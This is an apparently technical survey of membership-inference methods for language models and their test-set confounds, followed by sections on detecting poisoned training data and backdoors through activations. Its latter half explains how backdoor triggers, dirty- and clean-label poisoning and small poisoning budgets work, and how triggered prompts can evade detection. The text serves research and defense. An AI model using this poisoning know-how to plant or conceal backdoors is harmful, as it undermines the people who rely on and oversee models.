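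Single neurons are the basis of NA-PDD, a method from Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*. It counts a feed-forward neuron as active on a text if its output exceeds a threshold. For each neuron $n$ it computes $f_{\text{train}}(n)$, the share of 100 known members on which the neuron is active, and $f_{\text{non}}(n)$, the same share for 100 known non-members. The neuron is a *member neuron* if

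$$f_{\text{train}}(n) > \alpha\, f_{\text{non}}(n), \qquad \alpha = 1.5,$$

and a *non-member neuron* if the reverse inequality holds. For example, a neuron that is active on 30 members and 15 non-members is a member neuron, because 0.30 is more than 1.5 × 0.15.

For a new text $x$, let $s_{\text{mem}}(x)$ be the share of member neurons that are active on it and $s_{\text{non}}(x)$ the share of non-member neurons. The method averages these over the layers where member neurons most outnumber non-member neurons, and computes

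$$R(x) = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{mem}}(x)}{\bar{s}_{\text{non}}(x)}.$$

If a letter activates 40% of the member neurons and 25% of the non-member neurons, $R$ is 1.6. The method predicts membership when $R$ is above a threshold.

With only 100 texts in each group, many neurons qualify by luck. A neuron that is active on 5% of members and non-members alike has about a one in four chance of passing as a member neuron. These neurons add noise but can't produce a high score by themselves, because Tang and colleagues tested the method on other texts. A more serious concern is that the neurons may respond to some other difference between the two groups.

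### What a score of 99.7% measures

NA-PDD's best result is an AUC of 99.7% on OPT-6.7B, a model released by Meta. Tang and colleagues built the test set for this result themselves so that members and non-members would not differ in date. They took news articles published in August 2017 and used half of them unchanged as members. For non-members, they altered the other half by machine so that the exact wording could not have been in the training data. They made three versions of the set, each with a different kind of alteration.

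| Non-members | NA-PDD on Pythia-2.8B | NA-PDD on OPT-6.7B | Best other method on OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated into French and back | 92.4% | 92.1% | 76.6% |
| 15% of tokens masked and refilled by BERT | 98.8% | 95.2% | 82.3% |
| Rewritten by another language model | 99.6% | 99.7% | 90.1% |
| Later Wikipedia articles, unaltered | 75.8% | 71.6% | 68.1% |

In the first three rows, a machine altered every non-member and no member. A detector of machine-altered text could therefore get a perfect score without any information about the model's training data. Tang and colleagues compared NA-PDD with nine other methods, all of which use a language model's outputs or activations. They report no text-only baseline, so the 99.7% can't be attributed to membership.

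Some of Tang and colleagues' results suggest that the rewriting matters a great deal. NA-PDD's scores are much lower on the Wikipedia articles and only 57% to 59% on abstracts of scientific papers, and neither had been rewritten. They suggest that technical text is harder to memorize, which could explain the scores on the abstracts but not on the Wikipedia articles.

The results for Pythia are also suspicious. Tang and colleagues state that both Pythia and OPT were trained on the news collection. But Pythia was trained on the Pile, and the collection is not among the Pile's 22 named sources, although some of the same articles may have entered through its general web pages. If many of the supposed members were never in Pythia's training data, a membership detector should have done much worse on Pythia than on OPT, but the scores were 99.6% and 99.7%.

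A text-only baseline would be easy to add. It could be trained on the same 200 labeled articles as NA-PDD and tested on the same remaining ones. If it also scored about 99%, NA-PDD's result would not be evidence of membership. A score near 50% would make that result much more interesting but still not conclusive, because subtle traces of rewriting can be easier to detect from hidden states than from word counts.

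The best test would separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of membership. A researcher could take articles published after the model's training ended and rewrite half of them. None of these articles would be in the training data, so any success at telling the halves apart would be due to the rewriting. Alternatively, the researcher could train one small model on the original articles and another on the rewritten ones. A membership detector should label the originals as members for the first model and the rewritten articles as members for the second.

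### Test sets that give away the answer

Confounds like this have affected membership research for years. WikiMIA, the source of the Wikipedia passages in the experiments above, takes its members from articles written before 2017 and its non-members from articles written after the start of 2023. This guarantees that the labels are right for many models, but it makes the two groups easy to tell apart by date. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that the attacks did better as the gap in dates grew, and that they often barely beat guessing when members and non-members came from the same distribution.

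Das and colleagues showed that two simple methods without access to a model outperform the best published attack with access on WikiMIA. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the attack identified 43.2% of members. A program that only checked whether a passage mentioned a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3%, and a classifier that counted words identified 94.7%.

Matching the dates removes only the most obvious difference between members and non-members. One test set used books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, all first published between 1850 and 1910. The library had added the members before February 2019 and the non-members later. At some point, the library changed the web addresses in its headers from ".htm" to ".html". Using clues like this one, Das and colleagues identified 55.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 18.8% for the published attack. Using only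 the text of the books, they still identified 16.6%.

Das and colleagues' closest parallel to NA-PDD's news articles is a set of image captions in which the non-members had been machine-translated into English. A special space character occurred in 0.30% of the members and in none of the non-members, because the translation program could not produce it. Das and colleagues combined short character sequences to identify 8.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best attack on the image model. The set's creators had selected captions to make the two groups hard to tell apart on average, but unusual captions still contained clues.

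Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this most directly in *LLM Dataset Inference*. They replaced WikiMIA's members with Wikipedia passages from the Pile's validation set, which the Pythia models had never trained on. Neither group now contained any members, but Min-K% Prob still separated them with an AUC of 0.7, about the same as on the original set. On Wikipedia passages from the Pile's training and validation sets, which have no gap in dates, its AUC was close to 0.5.

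The *LUMIA* probes beat text-only classifiers on the sets with different dates, scoring 0.93 on one Wikipedia set and 0.86 on one set of scientific papers, while the classifiers scored 0.799 and 0.756. But the classifiers were deliberately simple, and hidden states may reveal the age of a text more clearly than word counts do. On these sets, the probes worked best at early layers of the Pythia models, around 3 to 5, as one might expect if they relied on names and vocabulary. *LUMIA* did not include a control that ran the same probe on a model trained on neither group.

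### When the filter creates the signal

The MIMIR benchmark avoids the gap in dates by taking members from the Pile's training data and non-members from its test data. The two overlap a good deal because web documents quote and copy each other, so it isn't always clear whether a test document is a non-member. MIMIR therefore has several versions, which remove non-members that share too many word sequences with the training data. The mildest filter removes a passage if over 80% of its 13-word sequences also occur in the training data, and the harshest if over 20% of its 7-word sequences do.

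The harsh filter removes all non-members except those with unusual wording. The table shows how this affects the AUC of a simple loss attack and of the *LUMIA* probes on Pythia-12B.

| Source | Loss, mildest filter | Probe, mildest filter | Loss, harshest filter | Probe, harshest filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.570 | 0.666 | 0.690 |
| General web pages | 0.516 | 0.600 | 0.574 | 0.660 |
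| Hacker News | 0.512 | 0.584 | 0.604 | 0.690 |
| Medical papers | 0.506 | 0.580 | 0.780 | 0.980 |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.485 | 0.600 | 0.921 | 0.950 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.770 | 0.878 | 0.930 |

Filtering the test set raised the probe's AUC on medical papers from 0.58 to 0.98. Filtering can't change what the model memorized, so nearly all of this increase must come from the choice of non-members.

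The scores with the mildest filter are the most informative, and apart from GitHub they are between 0.57 and 0.60. They may include a weak membership signal. But Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues chose the best of the model's 36 layers using scores from only about 400 test texts, and the AUC for a test of that size has a standard error of about 0.03. They averaged three repetitions, which reduces the noise somewhat, but picking the highest of many noisy scores could still raise the result by several hundredths even if there were no membership signal.

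The near-perfect MIMIR results in *AttenMIA* probably have the same weakness. On Pythia-6.9B, its attack had an AUC of 0.97 for medical papers and 1.0 for mathematics exercises. A simple perplexity attack scored 0.70 and 0.86 on the same texts. It usually scores far lower with the mildest filter, so the experiment probably used a harsh filter. The comparison didn't include a text-only classifier, which might have done just as well.

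Even removing duplicates can make members and non-members differ. Suppose a rare document occurs twice in a corpus, and after splitting the corpus the developers remove duplicates within the training set and test documents that match training documents, but not duplicates within the test set. One copy is removed if both land in the training set, while both remain if they land in the test set. Such rare documents are then more common among the non-members. Removing duplicates from the whole corpus before splitting it avoids this problem.

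### Splitting the data at a checkpoint

Models with public checkpoints and a public training order make a much cleaner test possible. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took a checkpoint from the middle of a training run and treated the texts used before it as members and those used shortly afterwards as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data, only chance determined whether a text came before or after the checkpoint.

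For the Pythia models, they used the checkpoint at step 97,000, just before the end of the first pass through the data. They trained text-only classifiers on 4,000 members and 4,000 non-members, and tested them on 1,000 of each. The AUCs were between 0.490 and 0.505, so these classifiers could not distinguish members from non-members by the text alone. They then tested six published attacks on five Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, and five of the attacks on OLMo 7B.

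| Test | Range of AUCs |
|---|---|
| Text-only classifiers, Pythia data | 0.490 to 0.505 |
| Published attacks, Pythia models | 0.487 to 0.513 |
| Text-only classifiers, OLMo data | 0.491 to 0.496 |
| Published attacks, OLMo 7B | 0.490 to 0.521 |

None of the six attacks on the Pythia models was significantly better than guessing. One of them, ReCaLL, measures how the loss on a text changes when an unrelated passage comes before it. Zaree and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.916 for ReCaLL on WikiMIA with Pythia-6.9B, but its AUC on the clean split with Pythia-2.8B was 0.498. The models differ in size, but the dates in WikiMIA are a far more likely cause of the gap.

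These results are averages over the whole corpus, so some kinds of text may still be detectable. GitHub is the obvious candidate, because earlier studies found that attacks did better on code. The standard errors were about 0.013, so the experiment also can't rule out an AUC of 0.52.

The attacks in this benchmark use output probabilities, except for one that also makes small random changes to the model's weights. None uses activations. The most useful next experiment here would be to run LUMIA, AttenMIA and NA-PDD on the same splits, which should be easy because the weights and labels are public. The direction that separated seen from unseen aliases in the fine-tuning experiments is also worth testing on them. Until someone runs these tests, high scores for activation methods on the older test sets are poor evidence that activations reveal membership. The same doubt applies to the free-energy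 score of Ke and colleagues, because its reported gains of up to 3.5% in average AUC come partly from WikiMIA.

### How well an expensive attack can do

Failure on a clean test could mean that the attacks are poor or that there is little to find. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, investigated this with LiRA, an attack that is far too expensive for ordinary use. The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a pool of texts, so about half of the models have seen any given text. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that saw text $x$ and another to the losses of those that did not. If $\ell$ is the loss of the model under investigation, the score is

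$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

Suppose reference models average a loss of 2.90 on a letter if they trained on it and 2.95 if they did not, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. If the model under investigation also has a loss of 2.90, the score is 1.65, and the probability of membership rises from 50% to 62%. The attack only compares losses on the same text, so how hard the text is to predict doesn't matter. Random assignment also removes the confounds described above.

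Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion weights on web text and used 128 reference models for each main attack.

| Training of the attacked model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 85 million weights, one pass | 0.699 |
| 302 million weights, one pass | 0.689 |
| 1,018 million weights, one pass | 0.553 |
| 44 million weights, one pass through all the data | 0.620 |
| 44 million weights, two passes through half the data | 0.744 |
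| 140 million weights, ten passes | 0.797 |

Individual texts therefore leave some trace, but it is weak after ordinary training with a single pass over the data. Repetition makes it much stronger. Larger models were more vulnerable when every model had the same amount of data, but vulnerability did not change steadily with size when larger models also got more data.

The attack was unreliable even on the texts it scored highest. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts for a model with 140 million weights, 287 were not members. Retraining the model with another random seed often changed whether the attack classified a given text as a member. Texts from late in training were easier to detect, in line with the gradual forgetting described in the discussion of training order. Longer texts were also easier to detect, but AttenMIA did best on the shortest WikiMIA passages. This is one more reason to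 doubt that AttenMIA mainly detects memorization.

A successful membership test is also not evidence that a model can recite the text. Among the training texts that were correctly identified, even the easiest to reproduce would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for weaker attacks. This is reasonable for attacks that use the loss, but LiRA does not use the hidden states, so a method that compared activations across reference models might do better. But it would need just as many extra models, which rules it out for the largest language models.

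### Adding up weak evidence from a collection

Authors usually want to know whether a developer trained on a whole set of novels, not on one particular paragraph. A signal too weak to classify any single passage may be enough to determine this when combined across many passages.

The method that Maini and colleagues call *dataset inference* needs two sets of texts from the same distribution. The *suspect set* contains published passages that may have been in the training data. The *validation set* contains comparable passages that cannot have been, such as unpublished drafts. The procedure is:

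1. Divide each set into parts A and B.
2. Compute many membership scores for every text, such as its loss, its Min-K% Prob and its loss relative to reference models.
3. Train a linear model on the A parts to learn which combination of scores best distinguishes suspect from validation texts.
4. Apply that combination to the B parts and use a t-test to check whether the averages differ in the direction that membership predicts.

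Learning the combination is useful because no single score worked on all 20 parts of the Pile tested. Separating A from B matters just as much, because a combination fitted to some texts will always appear to work on those texts.

They tested this on Pythia models with the Pile's training and validation sets. Comparing training with validation data gave p-values below 0.1 for every part of the Pile, while comparing two validation sets always gave p-values above 0.5. The consistency across so many parts is convincing, but 0.1 is a lenient threshold for a single accusation, since it allows one false alarm in ten. The p-values above 0.5 are odd, because a well-calibrated test should give values below 0.5 about half the time when there is no difference. The test may be cautious, which is safer here than producing too many false alarms.

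The gain from adding up evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and members score $d$ higher on average. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.52 corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.07, which is useless for a single text. With $n$ texts in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$, so the test statistic is expected to be

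$$z = d\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}.$$

| AUC for single texts | Separation $d$ | $z$ with 1,000 texts per group | $z$ with 5,000 | $z$ with 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.035 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.52 | 0.071 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.55 | 0.178 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 17.8 |

At an AUC of 0.52, comparing 1,000 texts per group gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.06, and comparing 5,000 gives about 0.0002. An attack that barely beats chance on single texts can therefore provide strong evidence about whether a large collection was in the training data.

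The formula assumes that the texts are independent, but passages from the same novel are not, because they share characters and a style. Suppose the collection consists of 50 passages from each of 20 novels, and scores within a novel have a correlation of 0.05. The 1,000 passages then provide only as much evidence as about 290 independent ones, and $z$ falls from 1.6 to about 0.9. The signal also shrinks if the developer trained on only some of the texts. If half of the suspect set was in the training data, $d$ is half as large.

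The formula holds for any difference between the two groups, including differences unrelated to membership. Suppose an author's published novels were copy-edited and the unpublished drafts were not, and the editing alone gives the detector an AUC of 0.51. With 1,000 passages per group, $z$ is 0.8 and the difference is too small to detect. With 20,000, $z$ is 3.5, which looks like proof that the developer trained on the novels. Collecting more text makes this false conclusion look stronger, just as it would a true one.

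A text-only check on a small sample doesn't remove this risk. The check by Wang and colleagues had a standard error of about 0.013, so it could not have distinguished an AUC of 0.51 from 0.50. They didn't need the check because their data was shuffled, but an author comparing novels with drafts would need it. The text-only classifier should use at least as many texts as the membership test.

Another safeguard is to run the test on a second model that cannot have trained on the novels, such as one whose training ended before they were published. If the published passages stand out by the same amount in both models, copy editing probably explains the result. If they stand out only in the first model, the evidence that it trained on the novels is much stronger, although the two models may also respond differently to edited prose.

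### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is also a collection, and contamination with its questions can make a model look more capable than it is. Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, proposed a method that uses hidden states. It computes a vector $z_i$ for each benchmark item and measures how similar every pair of items is:

$$K_{ij} = \exp\!\big(-\gamma \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2\big).$$

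The investigator then fine-tunes a copy of the model on the benchmark and computes the similarities again. The *kernel divergence score* measures how much they changed. The assumption is that fine-tuning changes the similarities between unfamiliar items more than those between items the model has already trained on, so a small change suggests contamination.

Unlike the probes, this method needs no labeled members. But the size of the change can't be interpreted on its own. Short arithmetic questions may show a smaller change than long legal ones for reasons unrelated to earlier training, and the learning rate and number of steps also affect the result. This makes the score more useful for comparing versions of the same benchmark than for comparing different benchmarks. Researchers who validate such a score by mixing known members and non-members also need a source in which the two groups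 don't differ systematically in other ways. In a mixture made from WikiMIA, the dates of the texts would vary along with the degree of contamination.

A good comparison would be a set of new, never-published questions written by the same people under the same rules as the originals. The new questions would have to match the originals in difficulty and format, a requirement that also applies to an author's drafts in dataset inference.

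### Marks that owners plant at random

Data owners who prepare before publishing don't need to search for comparable texts. An owner generates 1,000 random strings by the same procedure, picks one at random to include in the published text, and keeps the other 999 secret. Later, the owner computes a model's loss on all 1,000. If the model never trained on the published string, each string is equally likely to have the lowest loss, so the published one has a 1 in 1,000 chance, however unusual the strings are.

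The owner can also use many marks, each chosen at random from two options. Suppose an archive publishes 20 letters and tosses a coin for each to decide which of two invented place names to add. If the model has a lower loss on the published version than on the unpublished one for 16 of the 20 letters, the probability of a result at least this good by chance is about 0.006. The coin tosses guarantee that the only systematic difference between the two sets of versions is that one was published.

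The difficulty is getting the model to memorize a mark. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, inserted invented sequences into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on those books. Existing attacks could not detect medium-length sequences repeated 100 times, but longer sequences repeated many more times were detectable, with an AUC of 0.75. Few authors would want the same meaningless text repeated hundreds of times in a novel, and a developer who removes duplicates or odd-looking text may delete the sequences. A positive result also shows only that the mark was in the training data, and the developer may have got it from somebody else's copy.

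So far these tests mostly use the loss, but the same design would work for activations. An owner could plant a few hundred random marks, reveal half of them and an equal number of unpublished alternatives to train a probe, and test the probe on the rest. Because chance decided which marks were published, a text-only classifier could do no better than guessing, so a probe that did better would have to be detecting an effect of training.

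## Finding poisoned training data

Unlike a data owner who plants random marks, people who check for poisoned data don't know exactly what to look for, because attackers keep their planted examples secret. Attackers usually want to create a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as a particular phrase. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. People who have the training set can search it for the planted examples, but those who have only the finished model must search for the examples' effects. They may find out what the planted data was about, what the trigger is, or only that the model does something unusual.

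### Clustering within a class

Early research on backdoors studied classifiers. In one attack, researchers added photographs of stop signs with a sticker on them to a training set and labeled them as speed limit signs. The network learned to classify ordinary signs correctly but to identify stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs.

The network gives a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker the same label, but for different reasons. In 2018, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looked for this difference in the activations. Their method has six steps:

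1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the examples by the class the network assigns them to.
4. Within each class, reduce the activations to 10 dimensions. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions and worked better than PCA.
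5. Split each class in two with k-means.
6. Decide whether either half is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for clean data. Chen and colleagues tried three checks. One compared the clusters' sizes, since the poisoned cluster should be smaller, but some clean classes also split 70 to 30. Another used the silhouette score, which was usually higher for poisoned classes, but a class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

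The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and have it classify that cluster. Because the new network was not trained on stickered stop signs labeled as speed limits, it tends to classify the poisoned images as stop signs. Chen and colleagues divided the number of examples classified as their training label by the number classified as the most common other class. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. It is stronger evidence than the clusters alone because it tests how a network classifies the examples when it hasn't been trained on them.

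The method correctly sorted 99.97% of handwritten digit images into poisoned and clean when 10% of each class was poisoned. The same clustering on raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so using the activations clearly helped. The method also perfectly sorted film reviews, after the researchers had added "-travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labeled them negative. That result is much less impressive, because anyone counting words would notice a nonsense word in about a tenth of the negative reviews.

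The method could have split a class into its natural groups instead of into poisoned and clean images. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with marked images of 4, 5 and 6. The clusters still separated poisoned from clean images with 99.9% accuracy. They suggest that the network had to tell 7, 8 and 9 from 4, 5 and 6, but never from one another. Training on these labels would have made the network's representations of poisoned and clean images differ more than those of the three digits did.

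### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, describe the examples with one label as two subpopulations, a large clean one and a small poisoned one. Their method gives every example a score instead of dividing the class in two. If $h_i$ is the activation vector of example $i$, $\bar h$ the average for its class and $v$ the direction in which the class varies most, the score is

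$$\tau_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

Suppose a class has 100 examples that differ along a single axis, with 95 clean ones at 0 and five poisoned ones at 10. The average is 0.5. Each example's score is its squared distance from the average, so each clean one scores $(0-0.5)^2 = 0.25$ and each poisoned one scores $(10-0.5)^2 = 90.25$. The investigator then removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as could plausibly be poisoned, and retrains the network. If at most five could plausibly be poisoned, the investigator removes seven (7.5, rounded down), including all five poisoned examples and two clean ones.

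Real activations have many dimensions, and the score works only if the poison influences the direction of greatest variance. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned and the averages of the poisoned and clean examples are a distance $D$ apart, the gap adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$ to the variance along the line between them, or 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75 in the example. If all the examples also varied along a second, unrelated axis with a standard deviation of 3, the variance there would be 9. The direction $v$ would then follow the second axis, and the scores would not help identify the poisoned examples.

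Tran and colleagues proved that a cutoff along $v$ catches nearly all the poisoned examples, and wrongly flags at most about as many clean ones, if

$$D^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 5% poison, $D$ must be about $11\sigma$. With 250 poisoned examples in a million, it must be about $155\sigma$. The method can succeed with a smaller gap than the proof requires, but rare poison is clearly much harder for it to find.

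The experiments used photographs from ten classes with 5,000 images each. The researchers added 250 or 500 images from another class, marked with a colored pixel or a small shape. After filtering and retraining, the network's misclassification rate on marked images was usually within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poison.

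The filter did worst where the backdoor was weakest. In one attack, training on 250 marked images of planes labeled as birds made the network misclassify only 74.2% of new marked planes, and 57 of the 250 remained after filtering. In the paper's main results, no poisoned images remained for any attack that worked more than 97% of the time. This makes sense if the score depends on how well the network has learned the mark, and it means the filter tends to miss the less effective examples.

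*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral signature method to models of program code, where attacks succeeded every time with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

### Training text has no classes

Both methods compare examples that share a label. A chatbot's training example is a prompt with a response, and a pretraining document usually has no label, so the investigator would have to cluster the whole corpus. Topic, language and length probably vary far more across the corpus than anything related to a trigger. The retraining check doesn't apply either, because a poisoned response has no original class for a new model to assign it to.

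*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RFTC, a method that uses a reference model instead of labels. RFTC compares each training response with the reference model's response to the same prompt and keeps those that differ greatly as suspects. It then clusters these by their TF-IDF-weighted word counts. Poisoned responses form tight clusters because they contain much the same output, while clean ones are scattered. RFTC beat earlier detectors on two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset.

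RFTC uses no activations, so it is a good baseline for methods that do. A tight cluster is not proof of an attack. For example, the mathematics answers in Tulu-3's training data that contain "I hope it is correct" might well form a tight cluster, but nobody seems to have planted them to do harm.

### Screening along a trait direction

An investigator who knows what kind of harm to look for can use a direction in the activations instead of the labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes *persona vectors*, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy. Software turns a description of the trait into instructions that encourage it and instructions that discourage it, and the persona vector $v$ is the difference between the mean activations from the model's responses under each. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*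 (2026) computes similar directions from 150 activations of each kind, using the layer where adding the direction changes the model's writing most while the text stays coherent.

To screen a training example with prompt $x$ and response $y$, the investigator has the model write its own response $y'$ and computes the *projection difference*:

$$\Delta(x, y) = \big(h(x,y) - h(x,y')\big)\cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

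where $h$ is the average hidden state over the response. Suppose one training response has a projection of 3.0 on the sycophancy direction, and the model's own response has 2.5. For another prompt the two values are 2.0 and 0. The first training response is more sycophantic, but the second differs more from what the model would have written (2.0 compared with 0.5), so training on it should push the model further toward sycophancy.

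*Concept Influence* (2026) tested this by filtering high-scoring examples out of datasets that cause broad misbehavior, then fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the rest. In every setting, filtering by projection difference reduced sycophancy more than filtering by influence functions, a gradient-based method that needs much more compute. Projection difference was the best method tested on two of the datasets, perhaps because the original model was already somewhat sycophantic and the score subtracts that baseline.

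In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) screened ordinary instruction data that no attacker had touched. Fine-tuning on such data can make a chatbot more willing to answer harmful requests. They found that the fine-tuned model still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts internally, but had shifted along a direction from refusing to complying. They therefore scored each training example by how far it would shift the model in that direction.

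The examples most likely to weaken the model's safety were open-ended questions, and their answers tended to be long. Length can strongly affect activations, so removing the longest answers is an important baseline for this method. The scores predict how an example will affect the model. The study shows that a high score is not evidence of poisoning, because harmless-looking data that nobody planted can have the same effect as an attack. This kind of screening can also miss a backdoor whose behavior has little to do with the chosen trait.

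### What different attacks leave inside a model

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of attack on language models. In both, the poisoned examples contain the trigger. Their labels are false in a *dirty-label* attack, like the one with the stop signs, and correct in a *clean-label* attack.

The researchers ran a clean model and a backdoored one on the same inputs, with and without the trigger, and recorded sparse-autoencoder features. For each attack they took the 60 features that contributed most to the backdoor and sorted them into four types. The table gives the activations of one example feature of each type and how common each type was in Gemma 2 9B, averaged over three kinds of trigger.

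| Type of feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger | Share, dirty-label | Share, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 51% | 21% |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 23% | 18% |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 18% | 41% |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8% | 19% |

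Dirty-label attacks mostly left interaction features, which are strongly active only when the backdoored model processes the trigger. Clean-label attacks relied more on features that the model also uses for ordinary text. Weight-modified features are the most useful to an investigator who doesn't know the trigger, because they differ from the clean model even when the trigger is absent. But they were among the least common, and finding them requires a clean version of the model.

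"Mixed" is partly a leftover category, because it includes every feature that fails the tests for the other three. The activation of the example in the table nearly doubled when the trigger was present, but it had to slightly more than double to count as an interaction feature. With a lower threshold, the difference between the two attacks might look smaller.

The difference matches how well existing defenses worked on Llama 3.1 8B. BEEAR cut the success of dirty-label attacks to 17.3% on average but left clean-label attacks at around 90%. RepGuard cut clean-label attacks to 30.6% but left dirty-label attacks at 91.7%. Zeng and colleagues reset suspicious features to the values they have in a clean fine-tuned model, and no attack succeeded more than 15.4% of the time. But they reported results from the setting that worked best against each attack, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger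 couldn't tell which setting that was.

Features that detect a trigger also may not control the behavior it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a trigger switches the output from English to French or German. Sparse-autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but some of these features did not control the switch in language.

How much a triggered prompt stands out also depends on which prompts it is compared with. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made its internal representation resemble that of a harmless one. The triggered requests were easy to distinguish from the same requests without the trigger, but not from ordinary harmless prompts. More generally, poisoned data may not form a separate group in a model's activations if the attacker tries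 to prevent it.

### A few hundred documents in a million

Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough to compromise models of very different sizes in the study of near-constant poisoning. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the clean documents:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.9 \times 250}{0.9 \times 250 + 0.01 \times 999{,}750} = \frac{225}{10{,}223} \approx 2.2\%.$$

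About 98% of the flagged documents are therefore clean. If the corpus grows to ten million documents and the attacker still needs 250, precision falls to about 0.2%. This problem didn't arise in the tests on classifiers because poison made up 5% or more of the poisoned class.

The detector can still be useful as a first filter. Poisoned documents make up about 1 in 45 of the flagged set, compared with 1 in 4,000 of the corpus, so a phrase they share is much easier to notice. Adding a second detector with the same error rates would raise precision to 67% if the two detectors' mistakes were independent. Their mistakes are rarely independent, because two detectors that both react to unusual wording will flag many of the same clean documents.

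A developer could also delete everything that the first detector flags. This would remove only about 1% of the corpus and leave 25 poisoned documents, which may be too few to create the backdoor. But the clean documents lost would not be a random sample, and a detector that flags unusual text could easily remove much of a rare dialect or most of the nineteenth-century letters.

### Reading the topic from a fine-tuned model

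Without the training set, an investigator can compare the suspect model with an earlier version of it. This is often possible, because many developers fine-tune open models whose original weights are public. Minder, Dumas and colleagues did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their hidden states,

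$$\bar\delta_j = \operatorname*{mean}_x \big( h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j(x) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x) \big),$$

at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens $j$. The web texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning data. As with Rane's fine-tuned models, the difference must therefore come from training and not from the texts.

The researchers interpreted $\bar\delta_j$ in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model name the word that a vector most resembles. For a model trained to prefer cats, the results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they added a multiple of it to the hidden states while the model wrote. When asked for a joke, a model trained on false facts about baking then wrote something like a cake manual.

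Researchers had deliberately given each of the 33 tested models an odd trait, a false belief or a secret word. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the activation results, could send five prompts to both the original and fine-tuned versions of each model, and had to describe the fine-tuning. It identified at least the general topic for 91% of the models, but gave a detailed, mostly correct description for only 30%. An agent without the activation results identified at least the general topic for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

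The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking whatever the input. When the researchers replaced this part of the hidden state with the base model's version, predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two.

If this explanation is right, the trace should weaken when the training data is more varied, and it did. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it considerably. With equal numbers of both, the agents' average grade was no higher than 2 out of 5, where 2 means roughly the right topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. With 250 poisoned documents in a million, there are almost 4,000 ordinary documents for each poisoned one, so this method would probably find nothing.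 It is better suited to a model that someone has fine-tuned on a narrow dataset without disclosing it.

### Matching a clean model to a suspect one

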